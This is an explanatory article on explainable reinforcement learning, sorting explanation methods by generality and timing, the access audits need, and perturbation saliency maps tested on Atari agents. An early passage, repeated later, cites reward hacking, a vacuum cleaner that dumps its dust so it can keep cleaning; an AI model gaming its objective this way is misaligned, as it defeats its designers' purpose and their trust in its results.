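# Explaining agents from outside or by design: model-agnostic, model-specific, post-hoc and self-explainable methods

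## Two ways of sorting explanation methods for agents

Explainable reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to make the behaviour of learned agents understandable to people. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action, such as a program that plays a video game or the controller of a robot. These agents learn how to act from experience. The result is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell by looking at the network why it picks one action over another. Researchers have developed explanation methods that range from coloured overlays marking the important parts of a camera image to controllers written as short lists of rules.

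Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers and found no consensus on how to classify them. Many of the schemes nevertheless sort methods by whether they work on any agent or only one kind, and by whether someone adds the explanation after training or the agent's own design supplies it.

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) distinguishes three groups that want explanations of a system: developers who need to check it before release, experts who work alongside it, and members of the public whom it affects. Among other problems, developers look for reward hacking, where an agent scores well on its objective while defeating the objective's purpose. The paper's example is a vacuum cleaner that throws out the dust it has collected so that it can keep cleaning.

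### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some *state*, takes an *action*, receives a numerical *reward*, and arrives in a new state. The task's designer sets the reward according to how desirable the outcome is (Puiutta and Veith, 2020, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*).

The formal version of this set-up is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. A real robot's sensors usually give it an observation that covers only part of the state. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) sets out a more general framework in which the agent keeps an internal state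 and updates it with every observation.

The rule that leads from what the agent observes to what it does is its *policy*. A deterministic policy picks one action for each state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of future rewards with the later ones scaled down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. The closer it is to 1, the more the distant future counts.

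The *action value*, or Q-value, is the return to expect from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. It matters for explanation because many agents act on it directly: they compute Q(s, a) for every available action and take the action with the highest value. Q-learning, a standard training method, improves these estimates one step at a time:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

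Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and the term in square brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one. The learning rate α sets what fraction of the gap the update closes. Suppose the old estimate is 6, the action brings a reward of 1, the best action in the next state has a value of 10, and γ is 0.9. The better-informed estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, so with α at 0.5 the Q-value moves from 6 to 8.

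For a small problem, the agent can keep its Q-values in a table with one row per state. A camera image can take far too many forms for that, so most methods replace the table with a function that approximates it, usually a neural network. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) note in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that people need additional steps to understand such agents. The network passes its input through many layers, which multiply it by learned weights and apply non-linear transformations. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of his online textbook on interpretable machine learning, Christoph Molnar points out that a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, and that no human could follow the exact path from input to output. An engineer with access to the network can print out every weight, but a single weight seldom corresponds to anything a person would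 recognise as a reason.

Traditional robots give engineers more to inspect than end-to-end systems do. Separate components estimate where the robot is, plan a route and control the motors, and an engineer can inspect what each component passes to the next. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent shift towards end-to-end systems, in which one learned model turns sensor readings directly into actions and the boundaries between those components blur or disappear.

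### A delivery robot

A small delivery robot shows what there is to explain. It is an invention for illustration, and its numbers come from no real machine. The robot observes two things: *o* is 1 if there is an obstacle ahead and 0 if the way is clear, and *b* is 1 if the battery is low and 0 if it is not. It has three actions, Forward, Detour and Charge. Its network computes an action value for each:

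- Q(Forward) = 10 − 8o − 5b
- Q(Detour) = 7 − o − 4b
- Q(Charge) = 4 + 4b

With two inputs that are each 0 or 1, there are only four states.

| Obstacle (o) | Low battery (b) | Q(Forward) | Q(Detour) | Q(Charge) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 4 | Forward |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 4 | Detour |
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 8 | Charge |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | 2 | 8 | Charge |

The robot takes the action with the highest value, so its policy is to charge if the battery is low, otherwise detour if there is an obstacle, and otherwise go forward.

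The robot's arithmetic fits on three lines, so anyone can check an explanation of its behaviour against what it computes. This would be much harder in a real network, which has a great many weights. Questions about the robot can still be ambiguous. When the battery is low, an obstacle lowers the value of Forward from 5 to −3 and the value of Detour from 3 to 2, but the robot charges either way. Whether the obstacle "mattered" depends on whether the question is about the values or the choice.

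### Any agent, or one kind of agent

A *model-agnostic* method works on any agent because it does not depend on the agent's internal structure, while a *model-specific* method relies on that structure and so works on only one kind of agent. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) distinguishes the two by the information they use. Model-agnostic methods use only inputs and outputs, whereas model-specific methods use internal details such as the weights of a linear model or the cut-off points in a decision tree.

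Both routes can lead to the same fact about the robot. Someone with no access to its workings could present it with a clear path and a full battery, then add an obstacle and see it switch from Forward to Detour. If the robot also displayed its action values, the test would show the value of Forward falling from 10 to 2. The same test would work on a robot that ran hand-written code instead of a network. Someone who could inspect the network would find the −8 in front of *o* and wouldn't need the test, but this method doesn't work on a robot whose controller has no such coefficient.

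In "model-agnostic", "model" means the trained system being explained. Reinforcement learning researchers also use "model" in an unrelated sense, for the rules of the environment (its transition and reward functions), and call an agent "model-based" if it learns or uses those rules.

### Added afterwards, or built in

The other distinction is when the explanation is introduced. A *post-hoc* method produces explanations after training, for an agent not built to be explained. A *self-explainable* agent provides the explanation through its own structure or outputs. Most of the literature calls this *intrinsic* explainability, and still commonly pairs it with post-hoc. For example, *TREX* (2026), a paper on explaining agents with several objectives, describes intrinsic methods as those that restrict an agent to structures people can naturally understand, such as decision trees, and post-hoc methods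 as separate techniques for interpreting an agent that is already trained and typically opaque.

The same rule can be either a self-explainable policy or a post-hoc explanation, depending on how it is used. The robot's policy can be written as a three-part rule: charge if the battery is low, otherwise detour if there is an obstacle, otherwise go forward. If engineers had trained the robot to learn a rule of this form and then installed it as the controller, the robot would be self-explainable, and the rule could not be wrong about the robot's choices because it would determine them. If they had instead trained the network and fitted the rule to its behaviour afterwards, the rule would be a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the original. Its value would then depend on its *fidelity*, how closely it matches what the network does. The match is perfect in this small example but need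 not be in general, and Milani and colleagues note that even a surrogate that performs reasonably well still explains the approximation and not the original policy.

It is hard to tell from the surveys which of the two approaches is more common. Puiutta and Veith concluded in 2020 that most methods mimicked and simplified a complex agent. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable surrogate to an opaque agent. But 20 of the 54 concern hierarchical policies, which split a task into sub-tasks, and only 12 of those 20 aim to make anything interpretable. The two surveys also differ in scope, since Saulières's counts exclude methods that produce something other than a readable policy.

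Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A *local* explanation covers one decision, for example that the robot charged just now because its battery was low. A *global* explanation covers the whole policy, as the three-part rule does. Global explanations are harder to get, but anyone who understands the whole policy can also work out the reason for a single action. Model-agnostic, model-specific, post-hoc and self-explainable methods can each be local or global.

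### Crossing the two distinctions

Generality and timing are separate questions, so in principle they give four combinations. Puiutta and Veith thought the two were mostly linked, with intrinsic models being model-specific and post-hoc methods usually being model-agnostic.

A person can understand a decision tree by reading it, but this approach works only for trees. Molnar made the same point more strongly in *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, from an older edition of his textbook, where the interpretation of an intrinsically interpretable model is model-specific by definition. His *Methods Overview* applies the distinction between model-agnostic and model-specific only to post-hoc methods.

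The word "usually" in Puiutta and Veith's claim allows for post-hoc methods that depend on a particular kind of agent, and there are many. Saliency maps, which show how much each part of the input mattered to a decision, can be model-agnostic or model-specific, as Gajcin and Dusparic explain. Some methods blur or remove part of the input and measure how the output changes, which requires only the output. Others calculate the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input, which requires access to the network itself. Three of the four combinations therefore have clear examples, but there seem to be none of a self-explainable agent whose explanation method is also model-agnostic.

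| | Post-hoc | Self-explainable |
|---|---|---|
| **Model-agnostic** | Perturbation saliency: alter part of the input and measure the change in the output | Reward decomposition: split the reward into named parts before training, so that the agent learns a separate action value for each part |
| **Model-specific** | Gradient saliency: calculate from the network's weights how sensitive the output is to each input | Decision-tree policy: train the agent so that its controller is itself a readable tree |

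Reward decomposition may plausibly fill the gap. A designer of the delivery robot might divide its reward into one part for parcels delivered and another for battery used. The robot would then learn two values for each action and add them together to decide. Comparing the two values would show how the robot weighed deliveries against battery use. This explanation comes from the agent's outputs rather than its internal structure, so it works whether a table, a tree or a neural network computes the values. Puiutta and Veith's claim holds for agents that people understand by reading their structure, but it does not cover agents designed to produce extra, meaningful outputs.

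Reward decomposition works with any agent architecture, but the agent must learn action values and its designers must split the reward in advance, so nobody can apply the method to a finished robot. Surveys also disagree about how to classify it. Puiutta and Veith list it as post-hoc, as do Gajcin and Dusparic, although Milani and colleagues describe the designer dividing up the reward before the agent starts learning.

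Circumstances often determine which of the four combinations is available. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) uses a post-hoc, model-agnostic method because outsiders cannot inspect the policies of the agents it deals with. A town council that wanted to understand a company's delivery robots would be in the same position, though the company itself could use any of the four.

### What a sequence of decisions adds

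Much of the early work on explaining neural networks dealt with classifiers, which take one input, such as a photograph, and return one label. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) connects this emphasis with an explainable AI programme run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, and argues that it drew attention away from systems that make a series of related decisions over time.

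Like a classifier, a policy network takes in a set of features and returns a single output, and researchers have applied saliency maps and other classifier tools to agents with some success. Baier and colleagues accept that such tools may reveal which features influenced an action, but object that the tools do not clarify how the action contributes to the agent's long-term objective or how the agent expects to handle the possible consequences.

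For example, when the robot has a low battery and a clear path, a tool of this kind would correctly name the battery as the reason for charging. A customer waiting for a parcel would probably want to know what would happen if the robot drove on, and how long the delay will be. Both considerations could affect the values of 8 for Charge and 5 for Forward, because each value is a total of expected future reward, but the totals don't show what went into them.

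An agent's action can also have causes in the past. Gajcin and Dusparic imagine an agent on a grid that has to pick up a key of any colour and open the lock of the same colour. If a user asks why it is moving right, a useful answer is that it picked up the blue key some time ago and is now heading for the blue lock. Standard explanation methods for classifiers treat each example as independent, but an agent's present state results from its earlier states and actions. The delivery robot's battery may be low because of detours it took earlier in the day, and neither *o* nor *b* records them.

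Sometimes an explanation also needs to include the agent's preferences. In another version of the same grid, some squares are ice, and stepping on one carries a small chance of a large penalty. An agent that crosses the ice to save time looks reckless until one learns that it puts speed above safety, which a list of the features in front of it would not reveal. Gajcin and Dusparic add that some methods for explaining classifiers use the training data set, and an agent that learned by trial and error has no natural equivalent.

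With agents, there is more to explain and more information to explain it with. Baier and colleagues distinguish the agent's decisions, the algorithm that produced them and the environment it acts in, any of which may puzzle a user. They also raise the case of an agent that changes its plan partway through, or meets an event its designers never modelled. For a similar reason, Saulières treats a sequence of actions as something to explain in its own right, between the single action and the whole policy. If the delivery robot sets off down a street, goes around a parked van and then turns back to its charger, each move agrees with a row of the table, but a bystander who has watched it change course twice needs an account that connects the three moves.

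## What access each method needs, and why surveys sort methods differently

A bystander who watches the delivery robot turn back to its charger sees only its movements. The company that made the robot can inspect its network and could have trained a different one. Both distinctions introduced so far depend on this difference in access. A method is model-agnostic or model-specific according to how much access to the agent's workings it needs, and only someone who controls the training can make an agent self-explainable.

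### Five levels of access

| Access | Who normally has it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded behaviour | Anyone who can watch the agent or obtain its logs | Summaries and graphs of what the agent did; a surrogate fitted to the log |
| Querying actions | Customers and outside auditors | Changing the input and comparing the actions; a surrogate fitted to situations of the user's choosing |
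| Action values | The developer, and anyone the developer shows them to | Measuring how strongly the agent favours an action; finding the decisions with most at stake |
| Gradients and activations | The developer; auditors by special arrangement; anyone, if the developer publishes the network | Gradient saliency; studying what the network represents internally |
| Control of training | The developer | Readable policies, reward decomposition and other built-in explanations |

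Records of an agent's behavior can fit more than one policy. Suppose a town council has recordings of the delivery robot from a day when it never met an obstacle while its battery was low. The recordings fit its real policy, which is to charge whenever the battery is low. They also fit a policy of going around any obstacle and charging only when the way is clear. Milani and colleagues raise the same problem for surrogates that learn by imitation. These surrogates learn only from the states and actions in the example runs, so they may not work well in new situations.

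Someone who can query the delivery robot can find out how it responds to a box in its path when its battery is low by putting it in that situation. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this black-box access, in which the user designs inputs, submits them and analyses the outputs. Four queries reveal this robot's entire policy. A robot with a camera has far too many possible inputs to test them all, and Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but cannot, without further assumptions, show that there is none.

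They call partial access to a system's workings "grey-box". One of their examples is access to the probabilities from which a system samples its output, and for many agents action values are a close equivalent. When the delivery robot's battery is low, it charges whether or not there is an obstacle, so only a tester who could see the action values would notice that an obstacle affects them.

Some agents have no action values. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes value-based training, which learns Q-values and acts on them, from policy-based training, which adjusts the policy directly and can handle continuous actions such as steering angles. Policy-based systems often train a second component, the critic, to estimate values. But the critic may estimate only how good a state is overall, and the finished robot can act without it. Even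 the manufacturer may therefore be unable to use a method that needs action values.

White-box access covers the network's weights, activations and gradients, and it allows conclusions that testing can't reach. Suppose the robot's obstacle reading *o* could be any value from 0 to 1, depending on how much of the path was blocked. Tests could never cover every value. An engineer who could read the three formulas would see that with a low battery Charge is always worth 8, while Forward is worth at most 5 and Detour at most 3, so the robot always charges. Casper and colleagues hoped that studying a model's internal computations would provide this kind of assurance, but they acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to do this thoroughly at scale.

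They also describe "outside-the-box" access, meaning information about how developers built and deployed a system: its code, training data, documentation and internal test results. This doesn't fit on the same scale, because an auditor might have the documents but no way to run the system. It also doesn't give the auditor control over training. An auditor who read the delivery robot's reward function might discover that it has no penalty for late parcels, but only the people running the training could divide that reward into parts or restrict the policy to a tree. Only they could add belief maps, which an agent learns alongside its action values to show which states it expects to visit.

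### The argument over audits

At the start of 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading AI systems had worked with black-box access and limited documentation. Casper and colleagues argued that this was inadequate. With black-box access, an auditor's findings depend on which inputs they think to try, and a developer who knows the tests can fix the system's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor also can't examine components separately, for example to learn whether a safe answer came from the model or from a filter placed after it.

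Casper and colleagues are particularly doubtful about explanations. Many black-box techniques for producing counterfactuals (descriptions of how the input would have to differ for the decision to change) do not reliably identify which inputs cause which outputs. Dishonest developers can also exploit black-box explanation methods to make a harmful decision appear to have an acceptable reason. They add that a poor audit can do damage by giving regulators and the public unfounded confidence.

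*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later in 2024, defends black-box access as the minimum that an informative audit requires. It argues that such access provides evidence about the actual system under audit, works whatever is inside the system, and carries less risk than stronger access. It also describes the results as guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That seems right for the inputs the auditor tries, provided that the system under test is the one in use and behaves the same when nobody is testing it. But the results are faithful only to behaviour, so an auditor can be certain that the robot charges in a given state and still be wrong about why.

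The two papers are compatible, since access can be necessary but insufficient, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* leaves open when an audit needs more. The access an explanation needs depends on the question. A council that wants to know whether delivery robots stop for pushchairs can learn a lot by testing them. If it needs to rule out a rare failure or find out why a particular accident happened, it will probably need the company's cooperation.

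Companies worry that auditors will leak their models, so Casper and colleagues propose *de facto* white-box access, where auditors run their analyses remotely and the weights stay on the developer's servers. Auditors could develop their tests on a mock version of the model and then submit them to run on the real one. However, some quantities that an auditor might request would allow someone to reconstruct the weights. Developers could also host auditors on site, much as nuclear facilities host inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency.

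Most of the evidence in this argument comes from image classifiers and language models. For reinforcement learning, Casper and colleagues cite work showing that access to an agent's internals helps people build stronger attacks against it. This supports their case that white-box access helps people find more failures, but it is little evidence about whether that access produces better explanations of agents.

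### What "model" means

Researchers use "model" in "model-agnostic" and "model-specific" to mean several different things. Gajcin and Dusparic call a method model-specific if it suits a particular type of black-box algorithm. Saulières uses the term for methods that suit a particular type of policy, and gives as examples work on deep Q-networks (DQN) and on recurrent neural networks. DQN is a training method that performs Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table, whereas a recurrent network is an architecture that carries information forward between steps. A method that reads a recurrent network's memory can therefore work regardless of the training algorithm, and a method that relies on DQN's action values can work regardless of the architecture.

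Some explanation methods also need a model in the reinforcement learning sense, meaning the rules of the environment. To tell a customer what would have happened if the robot had driven on with a low battery, a method has to predict how the battery and the street would have changed. Such a method might work with any network but still need a simulator. Milani and colleagues describe methods that instead learn an approximation of the transition function, though errors in that approximation can carry over into the explanation.

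*Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) sorts techniques by whether they transfer to other agents in other environments. Domain-agnostic techniques do, while domain-specific ones don't because they depend on knowledge of one agent's world. A technique can be domain-agnostic without being model-agnostic. One of the paper's examples is ARTUE, an agent that compares what it observes with what its plan predicted and generates an explanation when the two differ. ARTUE's approach suits many environments, but it requires a planner and a controller that monitors the plan, and a network that maps observations directly to actions has neither.

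Another of their examples is a system that gives spoken-style reasons for an agent's moves. Its designers recorded people thinking aloud as they played the video game Frogger, and trained a neural network on the recordings. Sado and colleagues classify the system as domain-agnostic, and a developer could repeat the procedure in other domains. But the trained network has learned from remarks about Frogger, so explaining a delivery robot's moves would require new recordings.

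Sado and colleagues also separate deliberative agents, which plan using an explicit representation of the world, from reactive agents, which respond directly to what they observe. White-box access can be more useful for a deliberative agent because it may reveal a goal and a list of intended steps. For a typical reinforcement learning agent, it gives weights and activations that still need interpretation.

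### Methods that don't match their labels

Perturbation saliency is a standard example of a model-agnostic method, but the perturbation methods that Saulières reviews measure different outputs. Some use both the policy and the agent's estimate of how good the state is. Several use action values, and one uses the *advantage*, the action value minus the value of the state. HIGHLIGHTS, which summarises an agent's behaviour in short clips, and VIPER, which copies an agent into a decision tree, both use action values to find the states where the choice of action matters most. All these methods can fairly be called model-agnostic because none depends on how the network is built, but outsiders who can observe only actions can't use them as they stand.

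SHAP, a technique for estimating how much each input feature contributed to an output, is hard to classify for a different reason. Its Kernel SHAP version needs only inputs and outputs, while DeepSHAP works only on neural networks. Saulières explains this difference but discusses both under the heading "Model-agnostic Approach". Of the ten works he names that use one or the other to explain an agent's actions, five use DeepSHAP.

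The term "post-hoc" can also be misleading. Puiutta and Veith define it by when someone extracts or generates the explanation. This may be why they and others, including Sado and colleagues, call reward decomposition post-hoc, since users see the comparison of values only once the agent is making decisions. But anyone deciding whether to use the method needs to know that the designers have to divide the reward before then.

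Surveys disagree most visibly about surrogates that replace the network they imitate. Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning (PIRL) trains a neural network, then searches for a readable program that behaves as much like the network as possible. Linear Model U-Trees fit a decision tree with a linear formula at each leaf to a network's action values.

| Method | Puiutta and Veith | Qing and colleagues | Milani and colleagues | Saulières |
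|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIRL | Intrinsic | Self-explainable | Post-hoc conversion | Surrogate |
| Linear Model U-Trees | Post-hoc | Self-explainable | Post-hoc conversion | Surrogate |
| VIPER | Not listed | Self-explainable | Post-hoc conversion | Surrogate |

Each of these methods turns an opaque network into something readable. Qing and colleagues classify the methods by the result, while Milani and colleagues and Saulières classify them by the process that led to it. Puiutta and Veith's entries are harder to reconcile, since both methods they list imitate a network.

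The result can work as a controller. Puiutta and Veith report that PIRL's programs drove a simulated racing car more slowly but more smoothly than the neural network did, and coped better with unfamiliar tracks. If a company replaced the network with such a program, the surrogate would become a self-explainable policy. A council could fit a decision tree to a delivery robot's behaviour, but only the company has the access needed to install it.

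Qing and colleagues' definition of fidelity reflects this mixture of uses. They measure a self-explainable agent's fidelity as the distance between its policy and that of an unexplainable agent. This makes sense when the policy is a copy of another agent's, but a readable policy learned directly has no original to compare it with.

### Where the surveys draw their lines

The four surveys first divide methods by different criteria. Puiutta and Veith classify them by when the explanation arises and whether it covers one decision or the whole policy. Milani and colleagues classify them by what the explanation communicates, which can be the features behind a single action, the influence of training or the environment, or the agent's long-term behaviour. Qing and colleagues classify them by which part of the reinforcement learning set-up they make understandable: the agent, the reward, the state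 or the task. They distinguish self-explainable methods from explanation-generating ones, which add a separate reasoning mechanism such as a causal model, only within the "agent" category. Saulières classifies methods first by what they explain (a policy, a sequence or an action) and then by how they explain it.

Surveys can put the same decision tree in different categories. Milani and colleagues put it under feature importance because a reader can trace which features led to an action. Saulières accepts that the tree explains individual actions but puts it under policy explanation, reasoning that the main product is a readable policy and that the explanation of each action follows from it.

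Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that build a surrogate, but the proportions vary with the form of the policy.

| Form of policy | Learned directly | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy of sub-tasks | 20 | – |
| Rules | 12 | 2 |
| Decision tree | 10 | 17 |
| Graph | 5 | 9 |
| Equation | 4 | 2 |
| Program | 3 | 5 |

(The surrogate figures add up to 35, one more than the total he gives.) Four of the tree works and eight of the hierarchical ones did not aim at interpretability, and leaving them out reduces the 54 to 42. The lead for direct learning comes from hierarchies and rules, while surrogates are more common for decision trees, graphs and programs. For trees, this is probably because, as Milani and colleagues note, they are not differentiable, so the usual gradient-based training doesn't apply to them directly. Imitating a trained network avoids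 this problem by turning the task into ordinary classification, with the network's actions as the labels.

Qing and colleagues object to borrowing categories from general explainable AI. They argue that these categories ignore central elements of reinforcement learning, such as reward and policy, because they come from a field concerned with prediction, where models don't interact with an environment.

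In his review, Saulières finds 49 works that make some part of the Markov decision process readable, such as the reward function, the transitions or the states. Of these, 33 use a description that is readable by design, and 16 convert an unreadable one. He suggests that the first group can count as intrinsic and the second as post-hoc. The borrowed categories can therefore cover rewards and environment dynamics, but they then group very different things together. A robot with a readable reward function and a robot with a readable policy would both be "intrinsic", though the reward function shows only what the designers asked for. The robot may have learned to do something else, as the vacuum cleaner did when it threw out its dust. The count also overstates how much of this work is about explanation, because 18 of the 33 works had other main aims.

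The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on the borrowed categories alone, but they are still useful. Sorting by target has its own ambiguities. Qing and colleagues complain that a policy written as a program fits two of Milani and colleagues' categories at once, and their own scheme brings back the intrinsic category under the name "self-explainable". Sorting by target also doesn't show who can use a method. For example, two methods might both explain a delivery robot's priorities, one by dividing the reward before training and the other by analysing recorded journeys. A council with no influence over the company could use only the second method.

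## Explaining any agent by changing its inputs

*Perturbation* methods change part of an agent's input and measure how the output changes. They range from blurring one patch of an image to testing every combination of inputs.

### Blurring part of an image

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, explained agents that had learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. To see whether a region of the screen mattered, they had to remove the information in it. Covering the region with a grey square would also add a new object with sharp edges, and the network might react to that, so they blurred it instead. Their method has five steps:

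1. Run the agent on the current frame and record the score that the network gives each action, just before it turns the scores into probabilities.
2. Make a blurred copy of the frame.
3. Blend the blurred copy into the original around one point, so that the blur is strongest there and fades with distance.
4. Run the agent on the altered frame, leaving earlier frames unchanged, and measure how far the action scores have moved.
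5. Repeat for a grid of points five pixels apart, and colour the frame according to the results.

If *I* is the original frame and *I′* the altered one, the saliency of a point is:

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²

Here π is the list of action scores. The formula squares the change in each score, adds up the squares and halves the total. Greydanus and colleagues made a second map in the same way from the critic's estimate of how good the state was.

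A tester can flip each of the delivery robot's two readings instead of blurring an image. When there is an obstacle and the battery is charged (*o* = 1, *b* = 0), the values of Forward, Detour and Charge are 2, 6 and 4. Removing the obstacle changes them to 10, 7 and 4, which gives a saliency of ½(8² + 1² + 0²) = 32.5. Making the battery low instead changes them to −3, 2 and 8, which gives 28.5. Flipping either reading would change the robot's choice.

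Greydanus and colleagues checked their method on agents whose weakness they already knew. At the top of the screen they added "hint pixels" that showed which action an expert agent would take, and they trained agents to copy the expert. Control agents saw random hints. The two kinds of agent played so similarly that the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching, but in all three games the saliency maps clearly showed which agents relied on the hints.

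Other findings depend more on interpretation. An agent that played Pong, a simple tennis game, beat its computer opponent over 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted its own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent had learned a fixed series of moves that worked because the opponent was completely predictable. This is plausible, but maps of single frames can't confirm it. Playing the agent against a less predictable opponent would be a better test.

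### Changes specific to the chosen action

The blur method adds up changes across all the actions, so it can highlight things that have little to do with the action the agent took. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap two enemy pieces. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move worse, so the blur method's formula marks it as important. The formula also marks a certain black pawn, because removing it makes a different bishop move more attractive.

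Their method, SARFA, corrects for both problems. It first uses the softmax function to convert the action values into shares that add up to 1, with each action's share proportional to *e* raised to its value. Δp is the fall in the chosen action's share when the tester changes a feature. If the change lowers all the action values by about the same amount, as removing the queen does, Δp is close to zero.

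SARFA then leaves out the chosen action and compares the shares of the remaining ones before and after the change. It measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is zero when the shares are the same and grows as they move apart. The final score combines the two parts so that it is low if either part is low:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

For the delivery robot's choice of Detour, this gives:

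| Change | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the obstacle | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Make the battery low | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

The obstacle gets the lower score, although most people would name it as the reason for the detour. Removing it makes Forward much better than Charge, and SARFA counts this as an irrelevant effect on other actions. But the robot takes the detour because the obstacle has made Forward worse. The correction therefore works well for features that affect only options the agent was never likely to choose, but it can undervalue a feature that rules out the best alternative. The scores also depend on the scale of the rewards, so multiplying every reward by ten would change them without changing any of the robot's choices.

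Puri and colleagues asked three strong players to mark the important pieces in 100 chess puzzles. SARFA matched their choices better than the blur method or an earlier method that measures only the change in the chosen action's value. This is good evidence that SARFA picks out the pieces chess experts consider important, but a chess program might choose the same move for different reasons.

### Testing maps against the agent

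Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, tested whether saliency maps reflect what the agent computes. They trained DQN agents on four games and compared five methods, including the blur method and SARFA. The other three were:

- **Occlusion Sensitivity**, which covers one small square at a time with a plain colour and measures the fall in the chosen action's value.
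- **RISE**, which covers random parts of the image many times over and gives a pixel more credit if the action's value tends to be high when the pixel is visible.
- **LIME**, which divides the image into segments of similar pixels, deletes random combinations of segments, and fits a simple model that predicts the action's value from the segments that remain.

Their *sanity checks* replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting with the output layer. A map that depends on what the agent has learned should change a lot. On 1,000 states from each game, most of the methods passed, but the blur method's maps changed little when the output layer was randomized. Using black circles instead of blur made little difference. Scoring only the chosen action, instead of all of them, made the maps depend much more on the learned weights, which supports Puri and colleagues'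 criticism. LIME did badly on one of the three measures of similarity, probably because its segments keep the same edges whatever the network does.

A map can pass these checks and still highlight the wrong pixels, so Huber and colleagues also used an *insertion* test. They started with a black frame or one of random noise and uncovered the real pixels in the order the map ranked them, about 1.2% of the frame at a time. If the ranking is right, the agent's output should rise quickly, which gives a large area under the curve.

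They measured two outputs. The chosen action's Q-value largely reflects how good the situation is. Its advantage, which they estimated by subtracting the average Q-value of all the actions, says more about why the agent preferred that action. They tuned the methods by trying 4,918 combinations of settings, and used only those that took up to about three seconds per map. They then ran extra tests with grey occlusion and a blurred version of SARFA. These are some of the average areas for Pac-Man, where only numbers in the same column are comparable:

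| Map | Q-value, black | Q-value, noise | Advantage, black | Advantage, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black | 3.08 | 0.54 | 1.23 | −0.52 |
| Occlusion, grey | 0.32 | 2.98 | −0.13 | 0.44 |
| Blur method | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| SARFA, black | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA, blurred | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 1.10 | 0.21 | −0.01 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.06 | −0.22 |

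Black occlusion did very well when the test started from a black frame, but worse than a random map when it started from noise. Grey occlusion did the opposite. On Frostbite and Space Invaders, a random map beat all seven tuned versions at predicting the advantage from noise, though grey occlusion and blurred SARFA did slightly better than random. Results also varied widely between states, and black occlusion's score of 3.08 had a standard deviation of 3.2. The pattern was different on Breakout, where LIME led on most measures.

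This is partly circular, because a map made by blacking out pixels will probably predict well what happens when someone blacks out pixels. Huber and colleagues concluded that none of the methods could identify the most relevant part of the input in general, and advised researchers to decide on a more specific question first. In Pac-Man, for example, none of the SARFA maps they examined highlighted the displayed score, while maps from the other methods often did. The score is a good sign of how well the game is going, but a player doesn't need it to choose a move.

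### Testing the stories people draw from maps

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers use saliency maps. Among 90 papers, they found 11 that used the maps as evidence for claims about an agent's behaviour, with 46 such claims in total. Forty of these claims offered an explanation of what the agent was doing, but only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

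Atrey and colleagues tested three such explanations using Toybox, a version of Atari games that lets researchers change the game itself. For example, they could move a wall of bricks instead of blurring its pixels.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it, and saliency maps highlight the tunnel. Atrey and colleagues found that this highlighting depended heavily on where the tunnel was. It weakened when they shifted the bricks to the left and strengthened when they shifted them to the right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern. The highlighting is therefore poor evidence for the popular explanation that the agent has learned a general ability to aim at tunnels, since it should then have followed the tunnel to its new position.

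The next test used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. The researchers altered the score in four ways, such as freezing it or replacing it with random numbers. The agent did worse by varying amounts, usually because it died early, but the highlighting stayed much the same. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The maps correctly showed that the score affected the agent's play, but gave little indication of how much a particular change would matter.

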